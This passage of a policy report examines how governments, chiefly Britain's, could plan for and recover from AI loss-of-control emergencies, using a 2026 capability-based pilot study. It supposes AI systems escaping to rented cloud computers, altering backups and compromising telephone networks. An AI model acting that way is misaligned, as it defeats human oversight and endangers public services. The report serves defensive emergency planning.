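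The surest remedy would be to keep some restrictions permanently or replace the affected equipment. Gruetzemacher doubts that governments would accept this unless the damage had been almost existential. In practice, ministers would have to decide how much uncertainty to accept to restore services. They would face growing pressure to reopen networks, and if the AI system stayed inactive, reopening them would seem safer than it was.

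Recovery would involve far more people than containment. Hospitals, banks, food distributors and local emergency planners would need backups that the AI system could not have altered. Participants in the American exercise wanted such backups for finance, food and health care, and a secure way to communicate if the AI system had compromised the telephone network. They disagreed about what to tell the public. Some thought people should disable dangerous machines themselves, while others feared people would destroy equipment needed for the recovery.

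Britain can already send warnings to phones. The Cabinet Office issued two emergency alerts to about half a million people during storms in January 2026. A plan that involves shutting down networks would need another way to warn people. In the European exercises, officials found specific advice for the most exposed organisations more useful than general warnings.

Preparing for recovery could also make containment more likely. Leaders who know that the country has enough food, medicine and backup power for a shutdown will be more willing to order one. Gruetzemacher considers this resilience politically easier than slowing AI development. It would also be useful in other emergencies, so the money would not be wasted if a loss of control never happened. *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (Jackson, 2026) argues that damaging AI incidents may become persistent as agents spread. If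 so, governments will need to be able to recover repeatedly.

### Planning by capability

Capability-based planning is the alternative to ranking risks by likelihood. Officials check whether, in many scenarios, the government could carry out tasks such as tracing an attack or restoring a hospital's records.

The United States used this method for its 2007 Target Capabilities List, which officials derived from 15 national planning scenarios. Twelve of them were about terrorism, so the list gave less coverage to other threats. Mengesha and colleagues add that the scenarios kept influencing the list long after the threats had changed.

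Britain's equivalent is the National Capabilities Assessment, which the Cabinet Office leads with support from the Government Office for Science. The 2026 assessment covered all 23 of the country's response capabilities and was the first to use a red team, a group that looks for weaknesses in a plan. Mengesha and colleagues think both the British and American systems could cover AI but lack a suitable set of scenarios. Earlier research on AI emergencies used only a few scenarios. For example, *AI Emergency Preparedness* (2024), by Wasil and colleagues, examined the US government's readiness for three, including loss of control.

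Mengesha and colleagues tried to build a broader set in a pilot study published in August 2026. They chose four types of crisis: loss of control, concentration of power, and the use of AI in biological and cyber attacks. For each type they picked three questions with two possible answers, then looked for a scenario to fit every combination, which gives eight scenarios per type. For loss of control, the questions were:

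- Is the AI capability in a few hands or widespread?
- Is the harm tangible or intangible?
- Has recursive self-improvement taken place?

This method deliberately includes unlikely combinations. A complete set would have 32 scenarios, but the paper gives the total as 28 in one place and 29 in another.

The researchers then listed 65 capabilities, each consisting of an action and a target, such as containing AI systems that are already in use. They rated 13 of them against the scenarios by answering five questions:

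1. Does the scenario create a need for the capability?
2. Could a competent government use it in time without having prepared for this purpose?
3. Would the response fail without it?
4. How much would it improve the outcome, on a scale of 1 to 3?
5. How much harm would using it do, on a scale of 1 to 3?

The answers depend on timing, so the raters went through each scenario step by step. They looked for the earliest point at which a government would need the capability, would know to use it, and could reach the target. If a model escaped to rented computers, for example, a government without a prior arrangement might not get the cloud provider's help before the damage had spread, so a rater would probably mark the capability as necessary but impossible to improvise.

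In the most demanding loss-of-control scenario, 12 of the 13 capabilities were both necessary and at least partly effective. Mengesha and colleagues conclude that a government with only some of them might in effect have nothing. Getting all 12 to work would be hard. If each had a 90% chance of working, independently of the others, all 12 would work only 28% of the time, rising to 54% if each had a 95% chance.

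Loss of control was also the hardest type of crisis to handle without preparation. The researchers measured the gap between how often scenarios called for a capability and how often a government could improvise it. It was 62% for loss of control and 57% for concentration of power, but only 38% for biological attacks and 36% for cyber attacks, where existing institutions could handle more of the response.

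To set priorities, the researchers compared several rules a government might follow, such as choosing capabilities that help in many scenarios or those that do the least harm. Mobilising institutions and acting jointly with other countries ranked near the top under most rules. The main exception was a rule that included only capabilities able to change the course of a crisis. Containing AI systems already in use ranked first under that rule, qualifying in 32% of scenarios, compared with 4% for mobilising institutions. This suggests that good coordination may help in almost any crisis but will rarely be enough to end it.

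These results are very tentative, and the researchers say their numbers are only illustrative. Each of the 13 capabilities had at most two ratings, all by the researchers, who had also written the scenarios. The other 52 capabilities had no ratings. A full assessment would cover at least 1,820 combinations of capability and scenario. The figure of 12 also comes from a single extreme case, and the number of necessary capabilities varied as much within each type of crisis as between types.

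The choice of scenarios may have made the demands look greater. When several scenarios fitted the same combination, Mengesha and colleagues preferred the more severe one, and they acknowledge that their set suits a future of rapid AI progress better than a slow one. This resembles the bias towards terrorism in the American list, although they are more open about their choices. They also accept that counting every scenario equally is a judgement.

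The method is useful mainly for finding out who would act in an emergency. It does not specify when a government should act, so it cannot replace emergency thresholds. Mengesha and colleagues recommend naming a lead institution for each type of AI crisis and checking which AI companies, suppliers and foreign regulators it could call on. Neither step would cost much, but they found that no body in Britain was responsible for working out which capabilities the government needs for AI. The Cabinet Office could begin by testing its 23 existing capabilities against one scenario in which a model escapes.
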